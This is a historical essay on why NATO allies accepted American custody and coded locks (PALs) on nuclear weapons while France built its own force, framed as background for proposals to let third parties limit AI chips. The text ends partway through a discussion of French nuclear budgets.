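# Why NATO allies accepted American-locked nuclear weapons, why France refused, and what this suggests about locks on AI chips

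## How American custody and locks worked

Nuclear sharing is an arrangement within NATO, the military alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949, chiefly against the Soviet Union. Allied forces train to deliver American nuclear weapons, which stay in American custody, meaning legal and physical possession, until the president releases them. From the 1950s, several members hosted these weapons on their territory, and most of the hosts also trained crews to fly or fire them in a war. In 1962 President Kennedy decided to add coded locks, known as permissive action links or PALs, so that nobody without the code could arm a weapon. France refused to be a host on American terms and built its own bomb. Some proposals for AI chips would let someone other than the owner limit or switch them off, which would put buyers in a position comparable to that of the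 hosts.

### The Soviet threat and the American stockpile

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a secret congressional hearing in 1962 that when NATO began, Soviet forces could have walked across Germany and France to the Channel (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Executive Session*, 1962). He was arguing for bigger allied armies and had reason to exaggerate the past danger, but Western planners of the 1950s broadly shared the fear. European governments put rebuilding their economies first and did not raise the divisions they had promised.

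President Eisenhower's administration turned to nuclear weapons to save money and manpower. The fullest official account is the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once top-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). NATO dates the arrival of the first American nuclear weapons for use in the European theatre to September 1954. Late that year, according to the *History*, Washington decided to make nuclear weapons available to NATO forces to compensate for the shortage of conventional forces. Two years later NATO adopted a strategy that relied on tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons from the start of a war.

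American law was an obstacle to arming allied units with nuclear weapons. Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred any person, including a foreign government, from possessing an American atomic weapon. The Act does not use the word "custody". John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, seems to have introduced it in December 1957, when he offered the allies warheads "under U.S. custody". NATO's military headquarters then defined custody as American control of access tight enough that an unauthorized person would have to use force to get at a weapon or secret information about it. Nobody specified how much force, so on that reading a single armed sentry could satisfy the law, and the Pentagon was soon relying on roughly that arrangement.

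Dulles made his offer two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023), a survey by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, credits the launch with making NATO's talks on sharing more urgent. The Joint Chiefs had drawn up terms in November, under which the United States would supply the people who held and maintained the weapons, while the allies would provide storage sites, guard them from the outside and house the Americans. NATO's heads of government, meeting in Paris that December, agreed to establish stocks of warheads in Europe on this basis, subject to agreement with each country concerned. The plan kept custody with the United States, although Dulles had disclosed in July that Washington was studying whether to transfer it to NATO itself.

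West Germany and Italy, two of the most important hosts, did not object to storing the weapons in the 1950s or even ask when or how they might be used, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, a collection of declassified records. Both countries accepted American custody years before the US government ordered any locks.

### From storage site to release

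Before the United States could station weapons for an allied unit, the two governments needed three kinds of agreement. An agreement for cooperation, which Congress could review, let them share secret nuclear information. A stockpile agreement settled how to share the costs, who would keep the weapons secure and how release would work. A third agreement, between the two armies, navies or air forces, covered details such as barracks, access roads and operating procedures. The president also had to approve each dispersal, the Pentagon's word for moving weapons out to the field. Early arrangements were less formal. Storage in Britain began with an oral understanding between air force chiefs in 1947, and Winston Churchill later gave his approval orally too.

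Each year Washington allotted a number of weapons to the American commander in Europe. The same general served as NATO's Supreme Allied Commander, so he both drew up the alliance's wartime requirements and held the weapons to meet them. He divided the allotment among planned strikes, a reserve and the campaigns of his regional commanders. American special-weapons units then took custody of the weapons near the allied forces that would use them.

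In normal times, the warhead for an allied artillery unit's short-range missile was kept apart from the missile in a storage site. Allied soldiers protected the site against saboteurs and enemy troops, while American soldiers guarded the warhead. In an advanced state of alert, the American commander could order his people to join the warhead to the missile, but the American custodian still held back a part the warhead needed to detonate. If the president authorized use, the order would pass down to the custodian, who would check that it was genuine, put back the missing part and release the weapon. Only then would the allied crew have a usable nuclear weapon, which it would fire under NATO command.

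This procedure suited units that could expect several hours' warning. Keeping warheads separate from their vehicles was what made American custody real, but it caused too much delay for units that had to be ready to fire within minutes.

### Two keys for Thor

The United States supplied Britain with Thor, an American ballistic missile that could reach the western Soviet Union from England, under an agreement of February 1958. The agreement was part of a wider nuclear bargain between the two countries and fell outside the NATO stockpile plan. The warheads reached England that October, and crews began mounting them on the missiles in 1959. Storing a vital part of each mounted warhead elsewhere would have slowed the launch too much, so the two governments relied on a dual key instead. A launch required two keys in the control panel, one held by the American warhead custodian and the other by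 a British officer.

The political scientist Richard Betts (2025), in *Nervous Allies and Trump*, distinguishes *positive control*, the ability to ensure that a weapon fires when one decides to fire it, from *negative control*, the ability to block its use. A dual key that works as designed gives both governments negative control over the missile but gives neither positive control on its own. The two governments were equal only in their control over that missile, because the United States also had bombers and submarines that no ally could restrain, whereas a host whose only nuclear weapons were American had no others to fire. Betts also points out that the two kinds of control conflict, since anything that makes a weapon harder to misuse also makes it a little harder to use in time.

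In the late 1950s the American military cared mostly about being able to use the weapons in time. A congressman who visited a Thor missile site in 1959 found that the British officer held both keys and that the Defense Department was indifferent to this. Pentagon lawyers had argued that the two-key arrangement complied with section 92. They conceded that the keys gave joint control of the missile, but said the American custodian's final say at launch amounted to full possession of the warhead. This argument depended on the American keeping his key. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) later wrote that custody at this point "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

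### "Titular possession"

Eisenhower knew how thin American custody was. In June 1959 he met General Lauris Norstad, the Supreme Allied Commander, to discuss Charles de Gaulle, who had just turned down American warheads in France. Eisenhower said the United States was willing to give allies effective control of the weapons, and added, "We retain titular possession only." Norstad was more cautious and warned that giving weapons away outright would cause trouble around the world. The quotation comes from the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, written up by his son and aide John Eisenhower, so it may not be verbatim, but it fits the president's policy. Betts reads the remark as reflecting Eisenhower's wish that the Europeans take over the main burden of their own defence, with real control of some weapons.

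Aircraft on alert show what American custody meant in practice. By early 1960 Norstad had authorized the allied air forces he thought capable to keep two aircraft per squadron ready to take off within fifteen minutes. By 1962 the usual number was four. Betts recounts that members of Congress visiting one airfield in 1960 found West German aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with German pilots in the cockpits. A single American enlisted man watched over each plane or two, and his instructions for what to do if the pilots tried to take off without permission were uncertain or impractical.

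Officials and members of Congress had been arguing for months over whether this was legal. The dispute began with a plan to let allied interceptors take off with American nuclear weapons before any shot had landed. Senator Clinton Anderson, of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought that merely attaching an American weapon to an allied aircraft created joint possession, and he drafted a change in the law to permit it openly. Representative Chet Holifield thought a guard beside a parked plane was almost as good as a guard at a bunker, but that "after the wheels are up" the president had given the weapon away without authority to do so. The State and Defense departments answered that the United States kept custody while the planes were on the ground, and that the president could lawfully let them fly once an attack was imminent.

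At the end of 1960 Holifield led four colleagues on a tour of more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Their advisers included scientists from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. In February 1961 Holifield wrote to the newly inaugurated Kennedy for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), warning of unauthorized use and accidental detonation under a "fictional weapons custody system". During the 1958 debates on the Atomic Energy Act, Defense officials had assured Congress that nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles. But in 1960 Norstad had put allied strike forces on alert with complete weapons aboard, and nobody had told the committee in time. The inspectors' report asked the administration either to bring practice back within the law or to ask Congress for a new law.

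The committee also considered who might take a weapon. Betts lists the three cases in the report: a deranged individual in the host's forces, a group of officers in a "colonels' revolution", and the host government itself in a period of extreme tension. The committee would not settle for better fences because the last two cases involve the ally itself, not just one individual.

Holifield was hardly neutral, since his committee existed to defend civilian control of nuclear weapons and he had denounced its "erosion" on the floor of the House ten months before the tour. But Eisenhower's private remark matches what the inspectors saw, and Lemnitzer did not dispute the point when Holifield told him in 1962 that there had been only "token custody". In practice, West Germany, and perhaps other allies with aircraft on alert, had some positive control over a few American weapons. They had it because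 the military had been in a hurry, not because a treaty granted it, and few people outside the armed forces knew about it.

### Why Kennedy ordered the locks

The report suited the new president, who wanted, in a phrase common in his administration, to get the nuclear genie back in the bottle. Kennedy held up further shipments of weapons for allied forces while his officials studied the problem. In April 1961 he issued a directive on securing the weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorized use, number 36 in the *NSAM List* of his national security memoranda. The Berlin crisis that summer made the matter urgent. That autumn, a memorandum to Kennedy titled *NATO Nuclear Safeguards* reported the findings of a Pentagon task force. It described the safeguards on weapons for American units as adequate against accident and seizure, called for stronger ones on weapons meant for allied units, and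 urged priority for a new device, the "permissive link".

The PAL was essentially a coded lock on the weapon. The American custodian would receive the code only after higher authority had approved firing. Until then, he could not release a usable weapon, and anyone who overpowered him could not expect to fire it quickly. Control had previously depended on a guard's willingness and ability to stop people, but the PAL moved the decision up the chain of command to whoever held the code.

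Kennedy resumed shipments without waiting for the locks. In April 1962 he approved about 1,000 more warheads for allied forces. The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a record of a meeting on 1 May 1962, gives the planned additions as 125 warheads for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defence, which would bring the total for allied forces to roughly 1,580 by July. At the meeting, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, admitted that the United States had acted in the wrong order by selling allies the missiles and aircraft first, and now felt bound to supply the warheads. He confirmed to Holifield that the shipments would go ahead before any PALs were in place.

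The order for the locks came five weeks later, on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Attached to it was an analysis by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who set out four possible aims in ascending order of difficulty. A lock might stop a lone psychotic. It might meet the legal and political requirements of American control. It might prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle, and it might make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it by force. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against the first danger and a real deterrent to the third. The fourth, he wrote, would need further development. Kennedy could choose among five programmes, for which the White House had these estimates:

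| Programme | Weapons covered | Total cost | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons for allied NATO forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| III | All weapons for allied NATO forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| IV | As III, plus American weapons committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
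| V | As IV, plus American weapons based in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the fifth and widest option. The Jupiters, intermediate-range missiles like Thor, were to get locks first. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had told the May briefing that work on them could begin late that summer, and that the Sergeant and Pershing battlefield missiles and bombs for strike aircraft would follow. These dates were all forecasts made before production started. The programme was still under way in March 1963, when the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it top priority for resources.

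American soldiers had doubts about the locks. Lemnitzer accepted their purpose but feared that a hurried device could in effect disarm his own side. Communications would be fragile in a nuclear war, and if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, troops in the field would be unable to use their weapons. He had reason to worry, since Holifield's party had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. Wiesner replied that commanders could hold the codes at whatever level they chose and, in an emergency, give them to the custodian in the field, which would restore both the readiness and the weaker control of the old system. The balance between positive and negative control therefore depended on where the government kept the codes as well as on the lock itself.

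The Joint Committee, by contrast, complained that the locks covered too many weapons. Its inspectors had recommended PALs on all weapons in NATO Europe, according to the Pentagon history, but by September 1962 Holifield was objecting that the administration had gone further than the committee expected. He saw no reason to put locks on weapons that were on American ships or wholly in American hands. The underlying dispute was over whether to treat allies and Americans alike. Officials at the White House, State and Defense favoured uniform rules; when they barred the more powerful two-stage bombs from allied alert aircraft, they took them off American alert aircraft too. Holifield thought this absurd, since NATO had never given every member the same weapons. Kennedy's order gave no reason for choosing the widest programme, but a lock on every weapon in NATO's commands was presumably easier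 to defend in Bonn or Rome than a lock on the allies' share alone.

### Whether the allies had a say

The American papers on the decision mention no consultation with allied governments about PALs and no allied objection to them. Kennedy told the secretary of defense to consult the secretary of state on the "political problems" of having some weapons assigned to American forces and others to allies, but that consultation was within the American government. Neither Holifield nor Lemnitzer mentioned an allied view when they discussed the locks in September 1962. Officials at the May briefing had wanted no detailed publicity about custody of the alert aircraft until PALs made that custody more effective, and this would have made frank consultation with allies difficult.

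Allied archives may hold protests or requests that never reached the American files. The Italian government, for one, asked for "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, according to records highlighted by the National Security Archive. Still, the American documents make it unlikely that Kennedy treated allied consent to the locks as a condition for ordering them. He could also argue that PALs took away nothing the allies had been promised, since they had agreed to American custody in 1957 and after, and the locks enforced those agreements. West Germany did lose an unofficial ability to use a few weapons without permission, but it could hardly have defended that ability in public.

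The history therefore gives only indirect evidence on whether a country will accept a lock that someone else controls. Hosts first accepted a loosely enforced rule about possession, and built bases, bought aircraft and trained crews around it. The locks came later, when refusing them would have meant that hosts gave up a role they already had.

### Bombs, hosts and control today

The American arsenal in Europe peaked at more than 7,000 weapons in 1971. The United States withdrew all its ground-launched and naval tactical weapons in the early 1990s, leaving only bombs for aircraft. In late 2023 Kristensen and colleagues, working outside government, estimated that about 100 remained at six bases in five countries: Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey.

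Not every American bomb stored in an allied country is meant for that country's pilots. Kleine Brogel in Belgium, Volkel in the Netherlands, Büchel in Germany and Ghedi in Italy each held an estimated 10 to 15 bombs for the host country's pilots to deliver. Aviano in Italy and Incirlik in Turkey each held an estimated 20 to 30 for American aircraft, though Turkey does not let the United States base those aircraft at Incirlik permanently. By these estimates, allied pilots would carry roughly half the bombs. Turkey and Greece also contribute aircraft in a reserve role, though Greece no longer stores any of the bombs.

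It is unclear whether Britain now hosts American nuclear weapons. The United States kept them there from 1954 until about 2007, when it removed the last from the air base at Lakenheath. Kristensen and colleagues did not count Britain as a host in 2023, but they found budget documents and construction plans suggesting that the US Air Force was preparing Lakenheath to receive bombs again, perhaps only in a crisis. NATO's page on its nuclear forces, updated in May 2026, does not settle the question because it lists neither hosts nor numbers.

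NATO says the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the bombs. An American squadron looks after them at each base where allied pilots would fly them, and would hand them over only on orders. NATO stated in 2022 that a nuclear mission also needs approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France, and authorization from the British prime minister as well as the American president. Kristensen and colleagues could not see why a British prime minister would have to authorize the release of American weapons, and doubted that so much consultation would happen in a war. The United States has promised since 1962 to consult the allies if time permits, but only the American president can release an American bomb, though a host country can still refuse to let its own pilots fly the mission.

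## Protection as the reason for accepting

The simplest explanation is that host countries accepted American control because they wanted protection. Neither West Germany nor Italy could have stopped the Soviet army alone in the 1950s, and each needed to know that the United States would fight. Having American nuclear weapons on their territory, with Americans looking after them, seemed to make that more certain, and this mattered more to the hosts than who could release the weapons.

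### Would Washington risk its own cities?

Extended deterrence is a nuclear power's promise to use its weapons to defend an ally. This promise is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on the nuclear power itself. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, attributes the difficulty to the protector having less at stake than the ally. A Soviet invasion would have threatened West Germany's existence but not that of the United States, which lay across an ocean and could hope to escape nuclear attack by staying out.

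The promise carried relatively little risk for the United States as long as the Soviet Union had few means of striking America. Sputnik changed that in 1957, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to an American city. A president who used nuclear weapons to save Hamburg would now expect to lose New York or Chicago. Betts thinks allies make this calculation themselves and conclude that the Americans would be irrational to keep their word.

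Europeans worried about small attacks as well as an all-out invasion. Hellmuth Heye, a retired West German vice admiral who sat on the parliamentary defence committee, gave an example in Time's *WEST GERMANY*. Suppose communists started a riot at the Volkswagen works, ten miles from the Soviet zone, and Soviet troops then occupied the plant, saying they had come only to keep order and would soon leave. Would the United States use atomic weapons over that? Franz Josef Strauss, the defence minister, wanted tactical nuclear weapons on German ground because he did not think weapons at sea would deter such an attack.

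### Why nearby weapons might help

The United States first put nuclear weapons in Europe because of their limited range. When the deployments began in 1954, it had no intercontinental missiles, and its bombers needed bases closer to their targets (Desmaele 2025, *Still a useful myth?*). Longer-range weapons later removed much of that need, but the weapons in Europe stayed and took on a political purpose.

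NATO wrote this purpose into its strategy in December 1967, when it adopted the doctrine of flexible response. The alliance would meet a Soviet attack first with conventional forces, then with limited use of the nuclear weapons in Europe, and only as a last resort with the American strategic arsenal. American officials hoped the middle step would keep a European war from growing into a nuclear exchange between the superpowers. European governments valued it because it "coupled" their defence to that arsenal, so Soviet leaders could not count on a war confined to Europe. The Americans and Europeans supported the same weapons for nearly opposite reasons, and they kept arguing about how the doctrine would work in practice.

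The coupling was supposed to deter a Soviet attack by letting Soviet leaders foresee that the president could hardly stay out of the war. A Soviet army advancing into West Germany would soon have run into American soldiers and, before long, American nuclear storage sites. The president would then have had Americans dead and nuclear weapons about to fall into enemy hands. Van Hooft describes the thousands of American troops in Europe as the "skin in the game" that made the guarantee believable.

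This reasoning also suggests why a host might prefer American custody to owning the weapons. Custody required Americans to live beside the weapons. If the United States had handed the weapons over, it could have taken its soldiers home, which is partly why Eisenhower was attracted to arming the allies. A government that feared being left alone might therefore have been safer with a weapon it did not control. This seems the strongest version of the protection argument because it explains why hosts would accept American control as well as American weapons.

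The coded locks weakened one part of the mechanism, because a president would have been under less pressure to fire a locked weapon before the enemy captured it. But Americans were still at the storage sites, and their presence probably mattered more.

West Germany's military leaders seem to have thought along these lines. An American memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection reports that they believed their country's security depended on American troops, whom they saw as a guarantee of American strategic support. But it also describes mounting evidence that Chancellor Konrad Adenauer and his advisers wanted a strategic nuclear force based in NATO Europe that the United States did not control alone. Even with American protection, Adenauer evidently still cared who controlled the weapons.

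### The silence of Bonn and Rome

The National Security Archive calls the West German and Italian governments "remarkably compliant" for accepting the weapons without objections or questions about their use, and notes that fear of Soviet military power was then at its height. This is probably the best documentary support for the protection argument. A government that cared mainly about controlling the weapons would have first asked how they would be used, while one that wanted them as a tie to the United States could postpone that question or might prefer not to raise it.

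Silence can have other causes, though, and West Germany was in a weak position to ask questions. In May 1954, the American secretary of defense asked the State Department to arrange storage of complete weapons there, and to seek an unrestricted right to use them if that seemed feasible. West Germany was still under Allied occupation and did not join NATO until a year later. *Memorandum of Negotiations Looking to Obtaining Storage and Use Rights* (Smith 1954), a State Department draft, reports that James Conant, the American envoy in Bonn, did not want to approach Adenauer until there was more progress on the European Defence Community, a plan for a joint Western European army with German units in it. Adenauer was trying to regain his country's sovereignty and get it accepted as a military partner, so he had little to gain by questioning the Americans about their bombs.

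American diplomats in Rome later discussed a "consent for use" agreement with the Italian government, according to another cable in the National Security Archive's collection. The early compliance therefore shows that both governments were willing to take the weapons without control over them, but they may not have been content to go without it permanently.

### Abandonment and entrapment

In 1984 the political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote that an ally fears both abandonment, in which its protector will not fight for it, and entrapment, in which its protector drags it into a war it does not want. Snyder noted that binding itself more tightly to its protector normally gives an ally less reason to fear abandonment but more reason to fear entrapment.

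Placing American weapons near the front bound the United States tightly to its allies. It made it harder for the United States to stay out of a war there, and more likely that any nuclear war would begin on the host's territory. Desmaele cites West German analysts who observed that a weapon that looks "tactical" from far away may well be "strategic" to the people living near its target. Betts adds that European governments worried more about abandonment, while their publics worried more about entrapment. If so, this helps explain why ministers accepted weapons that many of their voters later marched against.

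Betts objects that a locked weapon relieves neither of the host's fears. The host cannot fire it if Washington stays out of a war, and cannot hold back the rest of the American arsenal if Washington starts a nuclear one. In his view, sharing the weapons is little more than symbolic as long as the United States can block their use. Even the loose arrangements of 1960 do not seem to have eased European strategists' doubts, since so few people knew of them.

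Betts is plainly right about physical control. A host could still have reasonably believed that the weapons made desertion less likely, because the protection argument requires only that an American president would find it hard to leave. Visible weapons with Americans around them are enough for that, whether or not the host can fire them. Betts concedes part of this when he writes that symbols do matter politically. He also attributes the allies' acceptance of the arrangement since the 1960s largely to the permanent American military presence and the fading danger of war.

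Two later episodes help show how much the weapons themselves contributed. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a new missile aimed at Europe, and European governments again feared that the United States would abandon them. NATO responded by stationing new American missiles in Europe. Betts observes that this strengthened American credibility symbolically but gave the allies no more control than before. Governments worried about American reliability had accepted more American-controlled weapons as the remedy, as we would expect if they accepted such weapons for protection.

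South Korea's experience suggests that American troops reassured allies more than American nuclear weapons did. In 1971 President Nixon withdrew one of the two American army divisions there, and President Park Chung-hee secretly began planning for a South Korean bomb. American nuclear weapons stayed in the country for another twenty years, but their presence did not reassure him. He gave up the programme after the United States combined pressure with new assurances, and Washington later dropped a plan to remove the second division.

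A more recent survey of South Korean elites, which Betts also discusses, fits poorly with the protection argument. The return of American tactical weapons under American control alone was the least popular nuclear option in the survey, and many respondents preferred some form of joint control. Betts infers that they worried mainly about entrapment, though he suspects that joint control would become less popular once people understood that it left Washington with a veto.

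### Do stationed weapons deter attack?

Governments may have wrongly believed that American weapons on their soil protected them. The main statistical test of whether such weapons protect allies is Fuhrmann and Sechser's *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), which compares two ways for a nuclear power to show that it means to defend an ally. It can tie its hands with a public treaty, which makes it harder to back out later. Or it can sink costs by spending in advance on something, such as bases and bombs on the ally's territory, that would be a waste if it did not intend to fight.

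The two political scientists searched declassified documents and other historical sources for every publicly known case between 1945 and 2000 in which a country stationed nuclear weapons abroad, and found 23. Most of the deployments were American, and some were Soviet or British. They then used data from 1950 onwards to compare how often other states attacked hosts with how often they attacked countries that had no foreign nuclear weapons.

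Countries formally allied with a nuclear power were markedly less likely to be attacked, and they fared much better than countries whose allies had no nuclear weapons. Stationing the weapons in an allied country made no further detectable difference. Many host countries were never attacked, but neither were many others, and the difference between the groups was statistically negligible. *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), the researchers' own summary of the work, concludes that an American guarantee backed by weapons kept elsewhere would protect Europe just as well.

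The finding has limits. Nuclear powers do not choose hosts at random. If they tend to put weapons where the danger is greatest, the weapons may have protected a host that is attacked no more often than a safer country, and a simple comparison would miss this. The sample is also small, at twenty-three deployments, and the European ones reveal little by themselves because the Soviet Union invaded no NATO member, with or without stationed weapons. The fairest reading is that nobody has found a separate protective effect of stationed weapons, and that any such effect is probably small compared with that of the alliance.

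The study also measures what happened rather than what ministers in the 1950s expected. Adenauer had no such statistics. If he thought the weapons would keep the Russians out, protection was his motive, even if the treaty alone would have been enough.

Kyungwon Suh tested the related belief that an ally is safer when its protector has a clear nuclear advantage over the enemy. In data on the superpowers' Cold War alliances, Suh found no evidence that a larger advantage made allies significantly less likely to become targets of military disputes. Europeans had feared that the American promise would weaken as the Soviet arsenal caught up. Suh's finding suggests that this change affected their risk of being targeted in a dispute less than they had feared.

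In a companion article, *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser examined why nuclear powers send weapons abroad. They found that protecting allies and projecting military power were important motives, while the wish to stop allies from building their own bombs seemed to matter little. Sorg's dissertation on American deployments divides protection into assuring an ally and deterring the ally's enemy, which is called extended deterrence. The data largely supported assurance, and also power projection, but not extended deterrence.

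Sorg's distinction fits the history fairly well. If the weapons did more to reassure the allies than to frighten the Soviet Union, they could have been worth hosting even though they added nothing measurable to deterrence. But both studies explain why the owner sent the weapons, and the host may have had different reasons for taking them.

Desmaele doubts that the bombs now in Europe do much to deter Russia or reassure allies, and argues that they remain there mainly because they help NATO's members manage their dealings with one another. Russian conventional weapons could strike the bases, and the aircraft carrying the bombs might not get through Russian air defences. Officials in Washington widely believe that a president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon in a regional war would choose a missile instead. She also cites interviews by the researcher Robert Bell with current and former American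 and NATO officials, who saw no purely military need for the bombs to be in Europe. Her case is persuasive for the present but weaker for the 1950s, when there were fewer alternatives to forward bases.

### Doubts about America in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's second term offers a newer test of the protection argument. When allies trust the United States less, they should want locked weapons less if the weapons' value depends entirely on trusting it to release them, but more if they see the weapons as a way to keep the United States committed.

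The allies have had reason to doubt American protection. By van Hooft's account, the administration ended aid to Ukraine in 2025 and imposed tariffs on allies as well as rivals. In early 2026 it announced that it would acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member, by any means necessary. It then went to war against Iran alongside Israel without notifying its allies, rebuked them for not sending their navies to the Persian Gulf, and threatened to leave NATO. In its defence strategy, it still promised nuclear protection but told Europeans to take over their own conventional defence. Betts had warned in 2025 that a president who bullied both allies and adversaries could make allies fear abandonment and entrapment at once.

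In June 2025 Britain nevertheless announced that it would buy twelve F-35A fighters, which can carry American nuclear bombs, and join NATO's nuclear mission with them. Britain has its own nuclear missiles on submarines, so it hardly needs the American bombs to survive. The purchase looks more like an effort to keep the United States involved in European defence and to support the alliance's nuclear role.

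The countries nearest Russia have also shown interest. At the start of June 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the United States was open to extending its nuclear deployments to more European countries, and that Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania might be willing to host bases for nuclear-capable aircraft. An unnamed source told the newspaper that no agreement was imminent (Höller, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*, 2026). Poland and Lithuania soon confirmed that they were in talks (Associated Press, *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence*, ABC News, 2026). Lithuania's defence minister said his country was "certainly not standing on the sidelines".

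Poland, however, denied that it planned to host nuclear weapons. Paweł Zalewski, the deputy defence minister, wanted his country to have an important role in deterrence but called hosting "an extremely serious matter" because of its political consequences. Andrzej Duda, the previous president, had welcomed the idea. Artur Kacprzyk, an analyst at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, told the Associated Press that Washington had repeatedly indicated that weapons so far east would provoke Russia too much. NATO had also assured Russia in 1997 that it had no intention, plan or reason to put nuclear weapons in new member states.

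Kacprzyk described a possible compromise, which he called "nuclear sharing light". Polish aircraft would qualify to carry American bombs, but the bombs would stay in other countries, and Poland's aircraft would serve as a reserve in case Russia destroyed the German or Dutch ones. Poland would take part in the mission without nuclear storage sites on its soil. It would also have no American custodians there, so the arrangement would do less to tie the United States to Poland's defence than hosting bombs did for West Germany.

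Washington seems to have wanted to reassure its allies. Two people briefed on the discussions told the *Financial Times* that the United States wanted to show its commitment to the nuclear umbrella while pushing allies to take on more of their conventional defense, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe* (2026). On 18 June Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced a six-month review of American bases and forces in Europe. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group met the same day and issued its first statement on nuclear deterrence since 2007, promising to modernize its capabilities and strengthen its planning. Earlier that month, a NATO official had told the Associated Press that the alliance's nuclear work was not linked to American decisions about conventional forces.

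If the bombs are meant to make up for departing troops, the allies are getting weaker protection than the Cold War hosts had. Van Hooft argues that when the United States plays a smaller part in Europe's conventional defence, it signals a weaker political commitment, because fewer Americans would be at risk. South Korea's reaction in the 1970s suggests that allies notice the difference.

Finland went further than Poland legally. Its parliament voted on 17 June to lift the national ban on nuclear weapons, and the chair of its defence committee called nuclear deterrence "the guarantor of peace in Europe". Two weeks earlier, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had warned that Finland would become a threat to Russia if it placed nuclear weapons on its territory, and that Russia would respond. At the end of July, Lrytas' *NATO kuriamuose planuose* (2026), a Lithuanian report citing the German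 news agency dpa, described NATO plans to expand nuclear deterrence in Europe, with more American weapons as one option. According to the report, Poland, Finland and Lithuania could be considered as sites if security worsened further. China Military's *NATO may accelerate forward deployment of nuclear forces* (2026), published by an outlet of the Chinese armed forces, treated this as the start of an "eastward nuclear expansion" that would raise the risk of nuclear conflict. None of these reports named a new country that had agreed to take the weapons.

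Interest in American-controlled weapons has therefore grown while trust in the United States has fallen, which supports the view that allies value the weapons as a tie to the United States. But the Russian threat has also grown, and the two causes are hard to separate. Poland began asking for a part in the mission after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Joe Biden was president. Van Hooft finds that European opposition to hosting the weapons, which came partly from fear of becoming a Russian target, largely faded after the invasion. Several of the interested governments, including Poland, are also hedging by joining talks on a French offer of nuclear cooperation.

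Protection also doesn't explain well which countries host the bombs. Belgium and the Netherlands do, while Poland and the Baltic states, which are much closer to Russia, do not. Bell (2022), in a doctoral dissertation on the nuclear mission, argues that allies decide for themselves whether to take part, and lists the balance of threat as one of three considerations in favour, along with how closely a country aligns itself with the United States and what rank it wants within NATO. A government has to weigh these against the extra cost and the opposition of its own voters.

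## Cost and American pressure as reasons for accepting

If the need for protection does not explain which allies hosted American nuclear weapons, the drawbacks of the alternative might. An ally that wanted nuclear weapons but would not take American ones had to build its own. Perhaps the hosts thought a national force would cost too much, or expected Washington to punish them for building one. The first explanation can be tested against budgets, while the second needs evidence that the United States made threats and that governments gave way to them.

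### What the French force cost

France shows what a medium-sized power had to pay for an independent nuclear force. Its *force de frappe* was to start with bombs carried by Mirage IV aircraft and later add submarines with missiles. The programme law of December 1960, printed in the Journal officiel de la République française as *Loi de programme militaire français* (1960), approved 11,790.5 million new francs of military equipment over five years. It listed thermonuclear weapons among its aims but did not give a separate cost for the bomb. The closest budget heading, for "special" studies and weapons, came to 4,928 million francs.

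When the government proposed a second programme in 1964, a senator on the finance committee went through the figures. Coudé du Foresto (1964), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Finances*, counted everything that went into the strategic nuclear force, including the means of delivery. His figures work out as follows:

| | 1960–64 | 1965–70 (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear force | 6.3 billion francs | 27.4 billion francs |
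| Average per year | 1.3 billion francs | 4.6 billion francs |
| Share of the equipment in the programme law | 54% | 50% |
| Share of all military equipment | 20% | 34% |

The nuclear force's share depends heavily on which total is used. A speaker in the Assemblée nationale (1964) that November expected 40 to 45 per cent of the new programme to go to the nuclear force. Coudé du Foresto gave 41 per cent, apparently because he added credits left over from the first programme to the total but not to the nuclear part. The planned force comes to roughly 19 per cent of all the military spending he expected from 1965 to 1970, which was about 146 billion francs.

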